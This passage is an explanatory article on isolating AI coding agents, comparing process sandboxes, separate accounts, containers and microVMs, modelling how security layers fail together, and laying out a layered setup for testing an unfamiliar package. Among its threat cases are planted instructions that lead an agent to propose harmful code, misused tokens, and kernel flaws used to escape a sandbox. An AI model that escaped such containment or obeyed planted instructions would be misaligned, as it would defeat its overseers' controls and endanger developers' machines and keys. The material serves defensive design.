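A separate account may also be more secure in practice. If the stronger sandbox can't build the project, developers may turn it off or share whole drives with it. An account they keep using will protect more than a virtual machine they abandon. The virtual machine also wouldn't have stopped a harmful build script or a misused GitHub token.

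The reply is that no sandbox stops these failures, so they don't count in favour of a weaker one. The mechanisms differ greatly in how well they protect against a kernel flaw. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* describes a common view among builders of server systems that containers with a shared kernel often aren't safe enough for agents and need a microVM or a program such as gVisor between them and the host kernel. One Kubernetes add-on for running agents on servers uses gVisor and can also use Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines. Microsoft's Azure Container Apps Sandboxes give each agent a microVM and block outgoing traffic by default.

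Those systems show that strong isolation is practical on servers, where the operator prepares the software and often runs code for many strangers. They are weaker evidence that it is practical on a laptop with half-finished work and years of installed tools. The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind.

Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents, and microVMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. A coding agent can fall into both categories. It runs untrusted code when it installs a new package with `npm install`, and it may also handle sensitive data if it can read the developer's keys. Speed is a good reason to use the process container for routine edits, but it doesn't reduce the risk of installing an unfamiliar package.

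The virtual machine's practical benefit depends on how often attackers will use a kernel flaw against a developer. They don't need one while the agent can read a key and reach the internet. A separate account, an AppContainer or a container can close those easier routes, and that should come first. After that, a kernel flaw is one of the main remaining ways to reach the rest of the laptop, so kernel separation becomes more useful.

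A company that requires a virtual machine also has to make developers use it. According to Anthropic, the only isolation Claude Code can enforce itself is its built-in command sandbox. A company can put a container definition in every project, but developers can still start Claude Code outside the container unless device-management software prevents it. InfoQ concludes that no single security model for agents dominates yet.

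### How layers combine

A developer can use several mechanisms together, as Codex's elevated sandbox does. Anthropic supports running its command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, where the sandbox adds limits on individual commands. It also offers an automatic mode in which a classifier, instead of a person, reviews each action. Anthropic doesn't count the classifier as an isolation boundary, so a sandbox still helps if the classifier approves a harmful command.

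Two layers help most when the same event can't defeat both. Let p and q be the chances that each layer fails on its own, and c the chance of an event that defeats them together. Then

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × p × q

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two layers each fail independently in 1 task out of 100. Both then fail in 1 task out of 10,000. If a shared cause also makes both fail in 1 task out of 200, the combined rate rises to about 1 in 196. A third or fourth layer may therefore add almost no protection if it depends on the same kernel or the same list of folders.

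Codex's restricted token and separate account share two weaknesses. A kernel flaw defeats both, and if the harness calculates the wrong folder, it may grant access to both the account and the synthetic SID. Letting someone other than the agent's developer set the outer limit reduces the second risk. Clubic reports that company administrators will soon be able to impose their own restrictions on MXC's process containers, separately from the permissions the developer chooses.

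Preventing the build script and GitHub token failures requires layers outside the sandbox. For persistent agents such as OpenClaw, which keep running between tasks, OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with trusted control services, automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for the agent. Microsoft's plan for coding agents also combines containers and filtered access with human confirmation for sensitive actions.

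For the shop project, a developer who wants to try an unfamiliar package could combine layers like this:

1. Share the project as read-only with a disposable virtual machine, and let the agent work on a copy inside.
2. Run the agent's commands in a sandbox within the guest, so that they can't change the agent's own settings.
3. Keep the GitHub token in a proxy outside the guest. Limit it to proposing changes to this one repository.
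4. Read the proposed changes before accepting or running them.

A mistaken deletion now affects only the copy, and the login key isn't in the guest. Code that exploits the guest's kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. If the inner sandbox makes the wrong folder writable, that folder is still inside the guest. A planted instruction can make the agent propose harmful code, but GitHub blocks the agent from merging it with the token.

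A reviewer can still miss a harmful line, and the proposed change may name the package without including its code. If the developer then runs `npm install` on the laptop, the package's setup script will run there without a sandbox. Until somebody has checked the package, the developer needs to install it and build the project inside the guest as well.
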